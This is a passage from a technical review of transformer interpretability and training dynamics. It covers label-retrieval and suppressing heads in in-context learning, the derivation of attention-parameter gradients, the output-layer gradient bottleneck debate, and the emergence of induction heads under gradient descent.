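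Gao and Gao expected training on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, because a preference for recent labels reduces accuracy more on such prompts. After 400 steps of this fine-tuning, ablating the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 nats for a model fine-tuned on prompts with few examples. The origin of the brakes is still unknown.

The brakes might also influence how a model handles examples that contradict each other. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had models infer an arithmetic operation from examples, one of which used a different operation. When the odd example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the model used that example's operation 81% of the time. The drop in accuracy depended on where the odd example appeared. Jiao and colleagues traced part of the drop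 to attention heads in late layers that shift their support towards the wrong operation, but neither group tested whether these heads overlap with the brakes.

### How much the named heads explain

To see how much of the effect goes through the readers, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty of them with their outputs on a class-flipped version of each prompt. The table gives the change in margin in nats, first for the labels "zorp" and "quil" and then for "foo" and "bar".

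| Model | Whole prompt flipped | Twenty readers patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −1.80 / −0.95 | −1.08 / −0.54 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −2.05 / −1.30 | −2.16 / −1.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.92 / −0.86 | −0.86 / −0.46 |

The whole effect passed through the twenty readers in SmolLM3, compared with about 60% of it in Qwen and about half in Llama. In Qwen, only about a third of the readers' output went directly to the logits, and attention heads and MLPs in the last six layers processed the rest. Llama's readers didn't depend on this later processing.

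The researchers also kept only the named heads active at the final arrow and replaced every other head's output with its output from a similar prompt. An initial set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of Qwen's margin with "zorp" and "quil". A later set of 189, about 16% of the model's heads, gave a margin 1.26 nats higher than the intact model's, while a random set of the same size gave a margin 0.98 nats lower than the intact model's. The 189 heads are enough to retrieve the label, but they don't reproduce the model's behaviour exactly, because many of the omitted heads push the output away from the answer. The test also left every other position intact, so it doesn't show how the label tokens acquire their contents.

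### Meaningful labels, model size and instruction tuning

Labels such as "animal" and "food" have meanings that can affect the answer. To separate this effect from that of the examples, Gao and Gao gave each prompt once with the natural labels and once with the two labels swapped. The examples and the meanings favour the same answer when the labels are natural, but different answers when they are swapped. Half the sum of the two margins therefore measures the influence of the examples, and half the difference measures the influence of meaning.

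The table gives the results for four sizes of Qwen3, in nats. The second-to-last row adds up how much each suppressing head reduced the influence of meaning.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin, exchanged labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Influence of examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Influence of meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
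| Suppression of meaning | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |

When the labels are exchanged, the two influences cancel in the smallest model, while the examples have the stronger influence in the largest. All four models have readers, brakes and a repeat signal, so the ability to follow exchanged labels seems to come from a change in the strength of existing parts. Gao and Gao emphasise that suppression of meaning rises with the margin for exchanged labels. But the largest increase in suppression, between the 1.7B and 4B models, coincides with a jump in the number of heads they tested, so the wider search may explain part of it.

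Some of their predictions failed here too. They expected the total effect of the brakes to grow with model size, but it fell from 3.8 nats at 4B to 3.3 at 8B. They also expected that adding the repeat signal to prompts without repeats would clearly raise the margin at every size. At 4B the margin rose by only 0.25 nats, which could be due to chance.

In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, the influence of meaning and the influence of the examples both grew by about 2.5 times, to 6.75 and 7.30 nats. The expected result was growth for meaning and little change for the examples. Without a new search, the 189 heads found in the base model preserved 79% of the examples' influence, while a random set preserved almost none. This suggests that instruction tuning left the retrieval heads in place, though the result comes from one model.

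### A small transformer trained from scratch

Gao and Gao trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task, with new random labels in every prompt. The model learned to store classes at the label tokens and retrieve them. One or two heads in the last layer were enough to retrieve the classes, but no repeat signal formed in any of six training runs.

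In hindsight, the model didn't need to distinguish prompts with repeated labels from those without, because copying the matching label was always correct in its training data. In a new training set, the answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five runs learned this task, and all four treated the two kinds of prompt differently, with margins of about 9 nats when labels repeated and 2 when they didn't.

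This difference is not surprising, because the training data directly rewarded it. It is more useful to know that a single direction could partly control it, as in the large models. In one run, adding this direction to prompts without repeats raised the margin from 2.3 to 8.0 nats, while adding a random direction gave 1.8. The effect was clear in three of the four runs, though in two of those the direction could only encourage retrieval or only prevent it. This supports the idea that pretrained models developed the signal because copying labels is often wrong in ordinary text, but it doesn't show that they developed it for that reason.

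### Beyond two classes

Gao and Gao measured attention on prompts with up to six classes, but they explain how the model reaches its answer only for two classes. One direction is enough to separate two classes, but more classes would probably need several directions, and the heads might store or match them differently. They also did not study long answers or instructions, and most of their prompts use single-token labels.

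Other work suggests that the number of heads involved varies. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave Pythia-1B eight examples all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The model almost never answered "dog", which is reasonable when every example has the same answer. Patching four heads from a prompt with correct labels restored 88% of the lost probability of "dog", so a few heads can have a large effect in some models.

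Liu also drew the labels from five nonsense words. Four models then put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the word that fitted the meaning. This is the result to expect if a mechanism copies labels from the prompt even when they follow no rule.

Gao and Gao found no step that resembled rule fitting or gradient descent, but choosing between two labels in the prompt doesn't require such a step. Tasks whose answer isn't in the prompt need an additional mechanism, such as function-vector heads.

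## How the loss gradient divides among attention parameters

Before training, the matrices of an attention head hold random numbers. Gradient descent turns them into something useful by repeating one step many times. It runs the model on some text, adds the per-token losses into a total L, works out how L depends on each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L. For a matrix W and a small learning rate η,

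new W = W − η ∂L/∂W

A backward pass computes the derivatives by applying the chain rule from the loss back towards the embeddings. When it reaches a head, it needs only one vector per position from the rest of the network, the upstream gradient g_i. This is the derivative of L with respect to the residual stream at position i just after the head has written to it. If the head added a small extra vector u there, L would change by about g_i · u, so a small addition along −g_i lowers the loss.

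### The gradient of an attention score

The head's output at position i is the sum of a_ij W_O v_j over the sources j. If one share a_ij grew while the others stayed the same, the loss would change at the rate

b_ij = g_i · W_O v_j

A negative b_ij means that reading source j helps. But the shares have to add up to one, so none of them can change alone. Raising the score s_ij raises a_ij at the rate a_ij (1 − a_ij) and lowers each other share a_ik at the rate a_ij a_ik. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

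∂L/∂s_ij = a_ij (b_ij − Σ_k a_ik b_ik)

The sum is the attention-weighted average of b over all sources. We call the whole expression r_ij. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive it for a single head followed only by an output layer. The expression also holds for a head deep inside a model, because later layers affect it only through g_i.

Suppose a head divides its attention 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among three sources with b = (−2, 0, 1). The weighted average of b is −1 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.8. The last column of the table shows the attention after a step with η = 1 applied directly to the scores.

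| Source | Attention | b | b minus average | Score gradient | New attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

The step raises the first score and lowers the other two, and the average of b falls from −0.8 to about −1.3. Source 2 loses attention even though attending to it does no harm, because the same attention helps more at source 1.

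The score gradients for one position add up to zero. Some models add a trained bias vector to every key, which shifts all of a position's scores by the same amount and leaves the softmax unchanged. The gradient of that bias is therefore zero, as *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) points out.

The factor a_ij also makes a head slow to learn to use sources that receive little attention. If a source had b = −10 but only 0.001 of the attention, and the average were still −0.8, its score gradient would be about −0.009. That is far smaller in magnitude than source 1's −0.6, although this source is much more useful. The gradient also vanishes when one source has nearly all the attention, because its b then nearly equals the average.

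### The four matrices

Write z_i for the averaged value at position i, the sum of a_ij v_j over j. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂W_O = Σ_i g_i z_iᵀ

∂L/∂W_V = Σ_i (W_Oᵀ g_i) (Σ_j a_ij x_j)ᵀ

∂L/∂W_Q = (1/√d_h) Σ_i (Σ_j r_ij k_j) x_iᵀ

∂L/∂W_K = (1/√d_h) Σ_j (Σ_i r_ij q_i) x_jᵀ

Every term is an outer product, a column vector times a row vector. The row vector is an input to the matrix (averaged over sources for W_V), and the column vector is the derivative of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. A step on W_O makes the head write more along −g_i whenever its averaged value resembles z_i. A step on W_Q moves the query at position i towards the keys of sources with negative r_ij and away from those of sources with positive r_ij. A step on W_K moves the keys towards or away from the queries by the same rule.

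*Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) derives the gradients of all four matrices for full GPT models with many heads and plots r_ij as a map. The map has the same triangular shape as the attention pattern, but is much sparser. In one example, GPT2-xl read "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of", with "Florence" as the target for the loss. In the head with the largest map among the model's 1,200, the gradient increased attention to "Italy" and reduced attention to "France". In another example, GPT2-small read "Cherry tomato is a type of", with "tomato" as the target. One head in a late layer attended mainly to the line break at the start of the prompt, as heads often do by default. The gradient pulled the query at "of" towards the key of "tomato" and away from the key of the line break. The gradient shows what a training step would make the head do, which Katz and Wolf note is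 not necessarily what it does at present.

### The QK circuit depends on what the OV circuit writes

The gradients are easier to compare when written in terms of the two circuits. Define

G_OV = Σ_i g_i (Σ_j a_ij x_j)ᵀ

G_QK = (1/√d_h) Σ_i Σ_j r_ij x_i x_jᵀ

These are the gradients that W_OV and W_QK would have if training adjusted the products directly. The actual matrices get

∂L/∂W_O = G_OV W_Vᵀ,  ∂L/∂W_V = W_Oᵀ G_OV

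∂L/∂W_Q = W_K G_QKᵀ,  ∂L/∂W_K = W_Q G_QK

So each matrix learns only through its partner. If W_O and W_V both started at zero, neither would ever change.

G_QK is built from r_ij, and r_ij is zero for every source if all the b_ij are equal. The b_ij are equal when the OV circuit writes nothing, when it writes the same vector from every source, or when what it writes differs only in directions that don't affect the loss. The QK circuit therefore gets no signal about where to attend until the OV circuit writes something that distinguishes the sources. In practice, the matrices start out small and random, so the signal is weak and haphazard rather than absent. With g_i held fixed, doubling W_OV doubles the signal.

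The OV circuit doesn't depend on the QK circuit in the same way. Under uniform attention, G_OV still pairs each upstream gradient with the average of the earlier inputs, which is usually enough to start learning from. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) gives the formula for a model whose OV circuit writes straight to the logits. A descent step moves the row of W_OV for token k along

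(1 − p_k) Σ_j a_ij x_j if k is the correct token, and −p_k Σ_j a_ij x_j otherwise

where p_k is the probability the model gave to k. A source token that often accompanies a particular answer therefore builds up an association with it, even if the head attends to everything equally. Once it has, reading that token lowers the loss by more than reading the others, and the scores begin to separate.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyzes a one-layer model that receives three tokens and predicts a fourth, which depends on the third. It assumes that the value matrix has already learned associations of strength β and that the query-key matrix starts at zero, so attention is initially uniform. One gradient step with learning rate η then raises the third token's attention score above the other two by an amount of order ηβ/6, so there would be no gap if β were 0.

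### The score gradient as an advantage

In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is its reward minus the system's average reward. If −b_ij is the reward for attending to source j, then the advantage of attending to j is −(b_ij − Σ_k a_ik b_ik). A descent step raises the scores of sources with a positive advantage. Litman (2025) proves in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* that the score gradient has exactly the form of an advantage-based policy gradient, a standard update rule in reinforcement learning.

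The result above is algebra, and it doesn't justify Litman's description of the backward pass as an optimal control strategy. Reinforcement learning subtracts the average reward to reduce the noise that comes from trying one action at a time. An attention head combines all its sources at once, so there is no such noise to reduce. The average appears in its gradient because attention shares add up to one.

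The rule also describes scores, but training changes W_Q and W_K, which set the scores for every position in every prompt. If sources 1 and 3 in the example above had the same key, a step on W_Q alone would change their scores equally. Their gradients sum to −0.24, so both scores would rise relative to source 2's, even though source 3 is the most harmful of the three.

Agarwal and colleagues use the formulas to describe a feedback loop between attention and values. If values could move freely, a descent step would change v_j by −η Σ_i a_ij W_Oᵀ g_i. When one position i accounts for most of the attention to source j, this changes b_ij by about −η a_ij ‖W_Oᵀ g_i‖², which is never positive. The source becomes more useful to position i, so i's score for j rises, and i then has more influence over the next change to v_j. For a single small step, this follows from the derivatives. Over many steps,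 it also requires that g_i doesn't change much and that other positions attending to j don't push v_j in the opposite direction.

Agarwal and colleagues compare the loop to expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between assigning data points to clusters and moving each cluster's centre towards its points. Attention corresponds to the assignments and values to the centres. They call this an interpretation and don't claim the algorithm's guarantee that every round improves the fit. Another weakness of the comparison is that a cluster centre persists from one round to the next, while a value is computed afresh from each prompt, as *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) observes. Only W_V persists, and every token in every text shares it.

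Their experiment adds little support. They trained one attention head to predict a Markov chain over eight symbols, and gave W_V a learning rate ten times that of the other matrices to imitate expectation-maximisation. This version needed about 430 steps to reach the loss that ordinary gradient descent reached in 1,000. But that loss was 2.058, barely below the 2.079 that uniform guessing gives, so the ordinary version had hardly begun to learn. They report no comparison with a higher learning rate for every matrix, which might have helped as much.

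Agarwal and colleagues also conjecture that any mechanism that routes information by content has gradients of this form, including Mamba, a recurrent alternative to attention. They say they have proved the conjecture for softmax attention, but the formula they print for it multiplies each advantage both by a_ij and by the derivative of a_ij, which counts the share twice. In the example above, it gives gradients of −0.22 and 0.12 for the first two scores, where the correct values are −0.6 and 0.24. The error is easy to repair. For any shares that add up to one, and any parameter θ that affects only the shares,

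∂L/∂θ = Σ_i Σ_j (b_ij − Σ_k a_ik b_ik) ∂a_ij/∂θ

This follows from the chain rule, because subtracting the average changes nothing when the shares have a fixed total. The effective weights that Agarwal and colleagues give for Mamba need not have a fixed total, so there is no reason for the average to appear in Mamba's gradients.

### Splitting the gradient by component and by path

The residual stream is a sum, so a head's gradient splits into terms at both ends. At the input end, x_j is the embedding e_j plus everything that earlier components wrote, w_j. Substituting this into G_QK gives

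(1/√d_h) Σ_i Σ_j r_ij (e_i e_jᵀ + w_i e_jᵀ + e_i w_jᵀ + w_i w_jᵀ)

The terms match the ones in the expansion of the attention score. The part with e_i w_jᵀ trains key composition, and the part with w_i e_jᵀ trains query composition. If w_j comes from a previous-token head, then w_j = P e_(j−1), where P is that head's W_OV, and the key-composition part becomes

(1/√d_h) (Σ_i Σ_j r_ij e_i e_(j−1)ᵀ) Pᵀ

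The sum in brackets records which current tokens should match which preceding tokens. It reaches the later head's matrices only through P, so an induction head can't learn to match until some earlier head has begun to copy the previous token.

At the output end, g_i is a sum over the routes by which a head's output goes on to affect the loss. Later components only add to the stream, so in the backward pass the gradient continues unchanged and also picks up a contribution from each of them. For one later head with its own W_QK, W_OV, a and r,

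g_i before the later head = g_i + Σ_m a_mi W_OVᵀ g_m + (1/√d_h) Σ_m r_mi W_QKᵀ x_m + (1/√d_h) Σ_j r_ij W_QK x_j

where g on the right is the gradient after the later head, m runs over position i and later positions, and j runs over position i and earlier ones. The term with W_OVᵀ returns through the later head's values, the term with r_mi through its keys and the term with r_ij through its queries.

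In the sequence A B … A, the previous-token head's output at B may not help predict the token after B. But if the later A should attend back to B, r_mi is negative there, and the key term pushes the previous-token head to write more of what the later head's query matches.

Repeating the expansion layer by layer turns g_i into a sum over complete paths. Their number grows quickly, since ten later layers of one head each give more than a million combinations of these four routes. A matrix acts at many positions, and its gradient is the sum over all its uses (*Architecture Before the Formula*, 2026). The expansion is exact if it includes the derivatives of the MLPs and of layer normalisation. But terms can cancel, so a large term doesn't show that its path strongly influenced training. Later work also uses such derivatives to estimate the effect of an ablation or patch.

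### Reading gradients as tokens

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, began this line of work by asking what information the gradient vectors carry. Without layer normalisation, the derivative of one token's loss with respect to the final stream is

Σ_k p_k u_k − u_t

where u_k is the row of the unembedding matrix for token k, and t is the correct token. If the model gives t a probability of 0.1, then u_t has a coefficient of −0.9, and the other tokens share positive coefficients that add up to 0.9. A descent step therefore pushes the output towards the direction of the correct token. The residual stream carries this vector back to every earlier layer, mixed with contributions from other paths.

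A gradient vector of this kind has the same dimensions as the residual stream, so Katz and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens scored highest. They trained GPT2-small to answer "Paris" after "Obama grew up in", using a single backward pass. In most layers, the negative of the gradient vector gave "Paris" or something related, such as "Macron". The vectors from the early layers were harder to interpret.

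Katz and colleagues, who studied only MLPs, found that a gradient step adds copies of the layer's inputs to the first MLP matrix and shifts the second towards the target token. They called this "imprint and shift". The gradients for an attention head have much the same structure. The gradient of W_V contains averages of the head's inputs, and the gradient of W_O contains g_i, which includes the target's direction.

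One test skipped the backward pass and added the outer product of the target's embedding and the layer's last input to one MLP matrix of GPT2-xl. This changed the model's answer to the given prompt about as reliably as established editing methods, but it carried over to paraphrases less well than the best of them. The target's direction is therefore enough for a crude edit, but the experiment doesn't show that it dominates when a model learns from many texts at once.

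A prompt of n tokens contributes n outer products to each gradient matrix, so the matrix's rank is at most n. In GPT2 and Llama2-7B, Katz and colleagues found that the rank of the MLP gradients equalled the prompt length more than 98.5% of the time, except in the last layer, where it was one. The last layer differed because they computed the loss only at the final token, and nothing after that layer's attention moves information between positions. When the loss is computed this way, all four gradients of a last-layer attention head also have rank one, because g_i is zero everywhere but the final position.

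*DAGER* (2024) states the bound for W_Q, W_K and W_V, with n as the total number of tokens in a batch. It also proves that if n is below the width of the stream and the gradients of the n queries are linearly independent, the gradient of W_Q spans the same space as the inputs to the attention layer. For a single head, the rank is also at most d_h. The bound set by n matters for short prompts and small batches, but not for pretraining, where batches contain far more tokens than the stream has dimensions.

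### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradients

The paths back to a head can begin at the loss for the next token or at the loss for a much later one. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, use this to explain why models compute information that is no help with the next token. They pick a layer and a position i and compute the gradient twice, once normally and once with the stream at that point treated as a constant, so that no derivative passes through it. This splits the gradient into three parts:

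- The direct part passes through the chosen point and comes from the loss on the very next token.
- The pre-cached part also passes through that point, but comes from the losses on later tokens, which depend on it through attention.
- The shared part doesn't pass through the point at all. It still affects what the model computes there, because the same matrices act at every position.

The parts add up to the full gradient exactly, since the method only subtracts a quantity and adds it back.

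Rofin and colleagues first tested the split on a task that needs something like an induction head. A two-layer model saw ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then ten more drawn from the tokens that had most often followed "A". Knowing that the previous token was "A" doesn't help the model predict the random tokens, but it needs this information later. To remove the pre-cached gradient, they used what they call myopic training, which blocks derivatives from the loss at one position to the keys and values at any other. To remove sharing, they used separate parameters for the two halves of the sequence. The table gives accuracy on the first token of the second half. In the simpler task, the second half consisted of the most common tokens of the first half, which a single attention layer can find.

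| Training | Simpler task | Induction-like task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Separate parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic, separate parameters | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Only the two-layer circuit needed the pre-cached gradient. This fits the path expansion, in which an earlier head receives its training signal through the keys of a later one. In natural text, a previous-token head can also learn from the direct gradient, because the previous token usually helps to predict the next one.

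Rofin and colleagues then trained a model on random games of Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. The model represents, to some extent, both the squares that affect which moves are legal next and those that don't. To find out why, they identified the directions in the trained model's residual stream that represent each square, then repeated the same training run from the start. At each step they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the model towards its final representation. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals, in arbitrary units.

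| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct gradient had no clear effect on squares that don't matter for the next move. The model learned those squares from the other two parts of the gradient, mostly the shared part. The results come from one training run and cover the 16 central squares.

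In a four-layer language model trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 nats. The myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations almost as clearly, while information about how far the story had progressed depended more on the pre-cached gradient in the middle layers. Myopic training blocks the gradient after the keys and values, so it also removes most of the gradient of W_K and W_V. In the formulas for a head, only the terms in which a position reads itself remain. Some of the increase in loss may therefore come from badly trained keys and values rather than from earlier layers failing to prepare information.

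Retraining large models takes too much compute, so for Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues removed one feature at a time and divided the change in later predictions by the change in the next-token prediction. Features with very high or very low ratios were more often about code or the formal structure of text. Features with high ratios were also less useful for predicting tokens several places ahead, so a large pre-cached share isn't a sign that the model is planning its next words. The ratio describes the gradient only near the finished model, and its derivation assumes that the model fits its data perfectly.

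All these splits are exact for plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with Adam, which averages gradients over recent steps and rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradients. Rofin and colleagues kept a separate average for each of the three parts of the gradient and applied the full gradient's rescaling to all of them, so that the parts add up to the full Adam step.

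### Does the output layer discard most of the gradient?

Backpropagation starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. This derivative has one entry for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the transpose of the unembedding matrix W_U gives W_Uᵀ (p − y), which has only d entries. The loss gradient reaches the parameters below the output layer only through this smaller vector.

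In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) argue that this step is a serious bottleneck. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, 95–99% of the norm of p − y lay in directions that W_Uᵀ maps to zero. The remaining part is perpendicular to those directions, so by Pythagoras' theorem it still has about 14–31% of the length of p − y. This is in line with the cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.3 that they report.

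The main experiment compared eight models of about 2 billion parameters, trained on 11 billion tokens. The models differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The full-rank model matched the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training total. Another experiment trained a smaller model on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A transformer can represent this language perfectly, but training failed as the vocabulary grew to 131,072 symbols.

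The low-rank output layer in the main experiment restricts which predictions the model can make, as well as the gradient sent back into the transformer. Five months later, Murugan (2026) separated the two effects in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* by reducing only the rank of that gradient, leaving the predictions and the updates to W_U unchanged. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving the gradient's rank raised the validation loss by 0.059 nats (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.101), while halving the rank of the output layer raised it by 0.180 nats. Most of the increase in loss in this kind of experiment therefore seems to come from the restricted predictions.

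Murugan also showed that the part of p − y that never reaches the transformer still trains W_U. In a smaller model, removing it from the update to W_U raised the loss by 0.625. He objects to the artificial language because a sequence of 64 identical symbols gives 64 losses but only one independent example. By his count, the largest vocabulary had about five independent sequences per symbol. In his own version, a model that saw 128 separate examples of each symbol reached 100% accuracy, while one that saw two examples repeated 64 times reached 26.6%. However, his model had no attention, and he replaced copying with a fixed, shuffled mapping between symbols. A transformer could learn a general copying rule from far fewer examples, so a shortage of independent examples is a plausible but unproven explanation of the original failure.

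The g_i that reaches an attention head is the correct derivative for the model as it stands, so it is misleading to call the missing part of p − y "discarded". A small change u in the final stream changes the logits by W_U u, and the missing part is perpendicular to every vector of that form. No small change to a head could reduce the loss along those directions unless W_U changed too. Whether a different output layer would make training faster is still an open question. Murugan tried several ways of feeding the missing part back into the transformer, and none reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. Godey and Artzi's attempts at a remedy slowed training. But Murugan's models were about a thousand times smaller than Godey and Artzi's, and removing directions from the existing gradient can't show whether adding new ones would help.

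## How gradient descent builds an induction head

An induction head needs three parts: previous-token attention in an earlier layer, matching in a later layer, and an output that uses the retrieved token. A new model has none of these parts, and each does little to lower the loss by itself. Since gradient descent moves parameters only in directions that lower the loss, there must be some gradient toward each part before the others exist.

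Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found where these early signals come from in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. They built on several earlier results. Gautam Reddy (2023) described an induction head with three parameters that set the attention scores directly. Bietti and colleagues treated the weight matrices as associative memories and showed that an induction head can form in three gradient steps. Nichani and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can learn to predict Markov chains from context if it is trained in stages. Muşat and colleagues instead trained all the parts at once.

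### The task and the model

Each prompt has N pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then repeats one of the items. The model has to output that item's label. Items and labels are vectors of D random numbers, redrawn for every prompt, so the model can't memorise any pairing. Each item also has a random position vector p, and its label has Mp, where the matrix M swaps the two halves of p. Because this relation is fixed, the model can use it to match a label to its item. The repeated item has no position vector.

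The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. In each head, a single trained matrix replaces W_QᵀW_K. The heads have no value or output matrices, so each retrieves a plain average of the vectors it attends to. Each layer appends what it retrieves to the stream instead of adding it, which keeps old and new information separate and grows the stream from 2D numbers to 4D and then 8D. The two attention matrices have 4D² and 16D² parameters and the output layer has 8D², for a total of 28D², or 28,672 when D = 32. The loss is the squared distance between the output and the correct label.

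Muşat and colleagues chose this design after training a more ordinary two-layer transformer, with separate query, key, value and output matrices, on a version of the task with eight pairs of tokens. When they rewrote its matrices in terms of tokens and positions, one simple pattern dominated each layer, and together the two patterns formed an induction head.

### From 28D² parameters to 19, and then to 3

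Most of the 28D² parameters never move independently, because the data have no preferred direction. Suppose every item and label in the training data is multiplied by the same orthogonal matrix E, which rotates or reflects them. The distribution of prompts stays the same, so the average gradient must stay the same too. But the rotation also turns any D × D block G of the gradient that relates content to content into E G Eᵀ. Therefore

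G = E G Eᵀ for every orthogonal E

If E reverses the sign of one coordinate, it reverses the sign of every off-diagonal entry in that coordinate's row and column, so those entries must be zero. If E swaps two coordinates, it swaps their diagonal entries, so all the diagonal entries must be equal. G is then a multiple of the identity matrix I, so one number describes the whole block.

Blocks that relate positions to positions can also contain a multiple of M, so each needs two numbers. Blocks that relate content to positions must be zero, because reversing the sign of every position vector would reverse the sign of the block. The table shows how many numbers remain.

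| Matrix | Content blocks | Position blocks | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Second attention layer | 4 | 4 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Output layer | 4 | none | 4 |

The total is 19 for any D and N. The argument holds only if the matrices already have this form. They start at zero, which fits the form, and every gradient step preserves it, so training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace.

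By the end of training, three of the 19 numbers were much larger than the rest:

- α makes each label attend to its own item in the first layer.
- β makes the repeated item attend, in the second layer, to the label that has retrieved the same item.
- γ makes the output layer return the label that the second layer retrieved.

These are the three parts of an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues trained these three and held the other 16 at zero, the loss followed nearly the same curve and fell slightly sooner. The other 16 therefore don't help the induction head form. The limit of 19 is a theorem, but the finding that three are enough comes from experiments with D and N up to 32.

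### Why the output forms first

To find how long each part takes, Muşat and colleagues trained only α, β and γ and treated training as continuous in time. For large N, and until the matching becomes strong, their equations are approximately

dγ/dt = (1 − γ) / N

dβ/dt = γ e^α / (2N²)

dα/dt = β γ e^α / (2N²)

All three parameters start at zero, so both heads attend evenly. The second head retrieves the average of the whole prompt, and the correct label makes up about 1/(2N) of it. That is enough for γ to grow, in a time proportional to N. This growth lowers the loss only slightly, from 1 to 1 − 1/(2N).

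The rate at which β grows depends on γ, because where the second head attends makes no difference until the output uses what it retrieves. Learning in the QK circuit therefore depends on the OV circuit. The second head also needs a signal to match, which the untrained first layer provides. In that layer, each label attends evenly to everything before it, including its own item, so it picks up a faint trace of that item. The trace has a strength of about 1/(2N), and the correct label's share of the second head's attention is also about 1/(2N). The gradient for β is therefore proportional to 1/N², and β takes time proportional to N² to grow.

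Finally, the growth rate of α has β as a factor, because attending to the right item in the first layer doesn't reduce the loss until the second layer matches on that item. As β grows, α grows with it, staying close to β²/2. The factor e^α then speeds up the growth of both.

Muşat and colleagues count a parameter as having emerged when it reaches 1/2. They prove that γ emerges first, in a time that grows as N, followed by β and then α, both in times that grow as N². With N = 100 pairs, the approximate equations give times of about 70 for γ, 9,700 for β and 17,000 for α.

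But the head doesn't yet work when all three have passed 1/2. With 100 pairs, the correct label then gets 0.504% of the second head's attention, compared with 0.500% if attention were even. In the approximate equations, α and β grow without limit as time approaches about 2.5N². In the full equations, the softmax stops this growth once the first layer attends almost entirely to the right item. The loss falls around this time, so the N² law still describes when the model learns the task. This explains why the loss can stay flat for most of training and then drop suddenly.

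The experiments agreed with the predicted times, but they used the theorem's assumptions and lower thresholds of 0.1 for α and β. They are therefore better evidence for the algebra than for how an ordinary transformer behaves.

### What the assumptions leave out

The zero start matters because the proof shows only that a model inside the subspace stays there. A model with random initial parameters starts outside the subspace and may or may not approach it. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, a follow-up with some of the same authors, proves a similar result for a broader class of tasks, but its evidence that training moves towards the subspace is also only experimental. An ordinary transformer couldn't use a zero start, because W_Q and W_K would both have zero gradient.

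The proof also uses the gradient averaged over every possible prompt, whereas a real batch adds noise in the other directions. This noise tends to average out when each step uses fresh prompts, and in experiments with batches of 512 the final matrices looked much as predicted. It would not average out in the same way over a fixed set of training prompts, which the model could also memorise.

Isotropic data have no preferred direction, so no word is more common than another and there are no lasting associations, such as "Barack" with "Obama". If the data are not isotropic, the argument no longer proves that each block is a multiple of the identity, and the model can learn to answer some prompts from memory. The follow-up allows such associations but treats all associated pairs as interchangeable.

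Omitting the value matrices may be the most important simplification, because copying then requires almost no learning. An ordinary head has to learn W_V and W_O, and its output is added to the same residual stream as everything else. The follow-up paper restores the ordinary residual stream, but it fixes what each head writes and gives each head a separate subspace. It only sketches an extension to trained value matrices.

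The timing theorem also assumes that all input vectors are perpendicular, that no position attends to itself, and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair. The last condition ensures that only the correct label has a trace of the item. If the item came from an earlier pair, every later position would also have a fainter trace of it.

### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies a less simplified transformer, with trained value matrices, layer normalisation and eight heads in each of two layers. Each prompt contained two handwritten characters with labels, then one of the characters again, and the model had to predict that character's label. The characters came from 50 classes, and the two labels came from a set of five and changed from prompt to prompt. The model soon learned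 to split its probability between the two labels in the prompt, which gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at that level for a long time, then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

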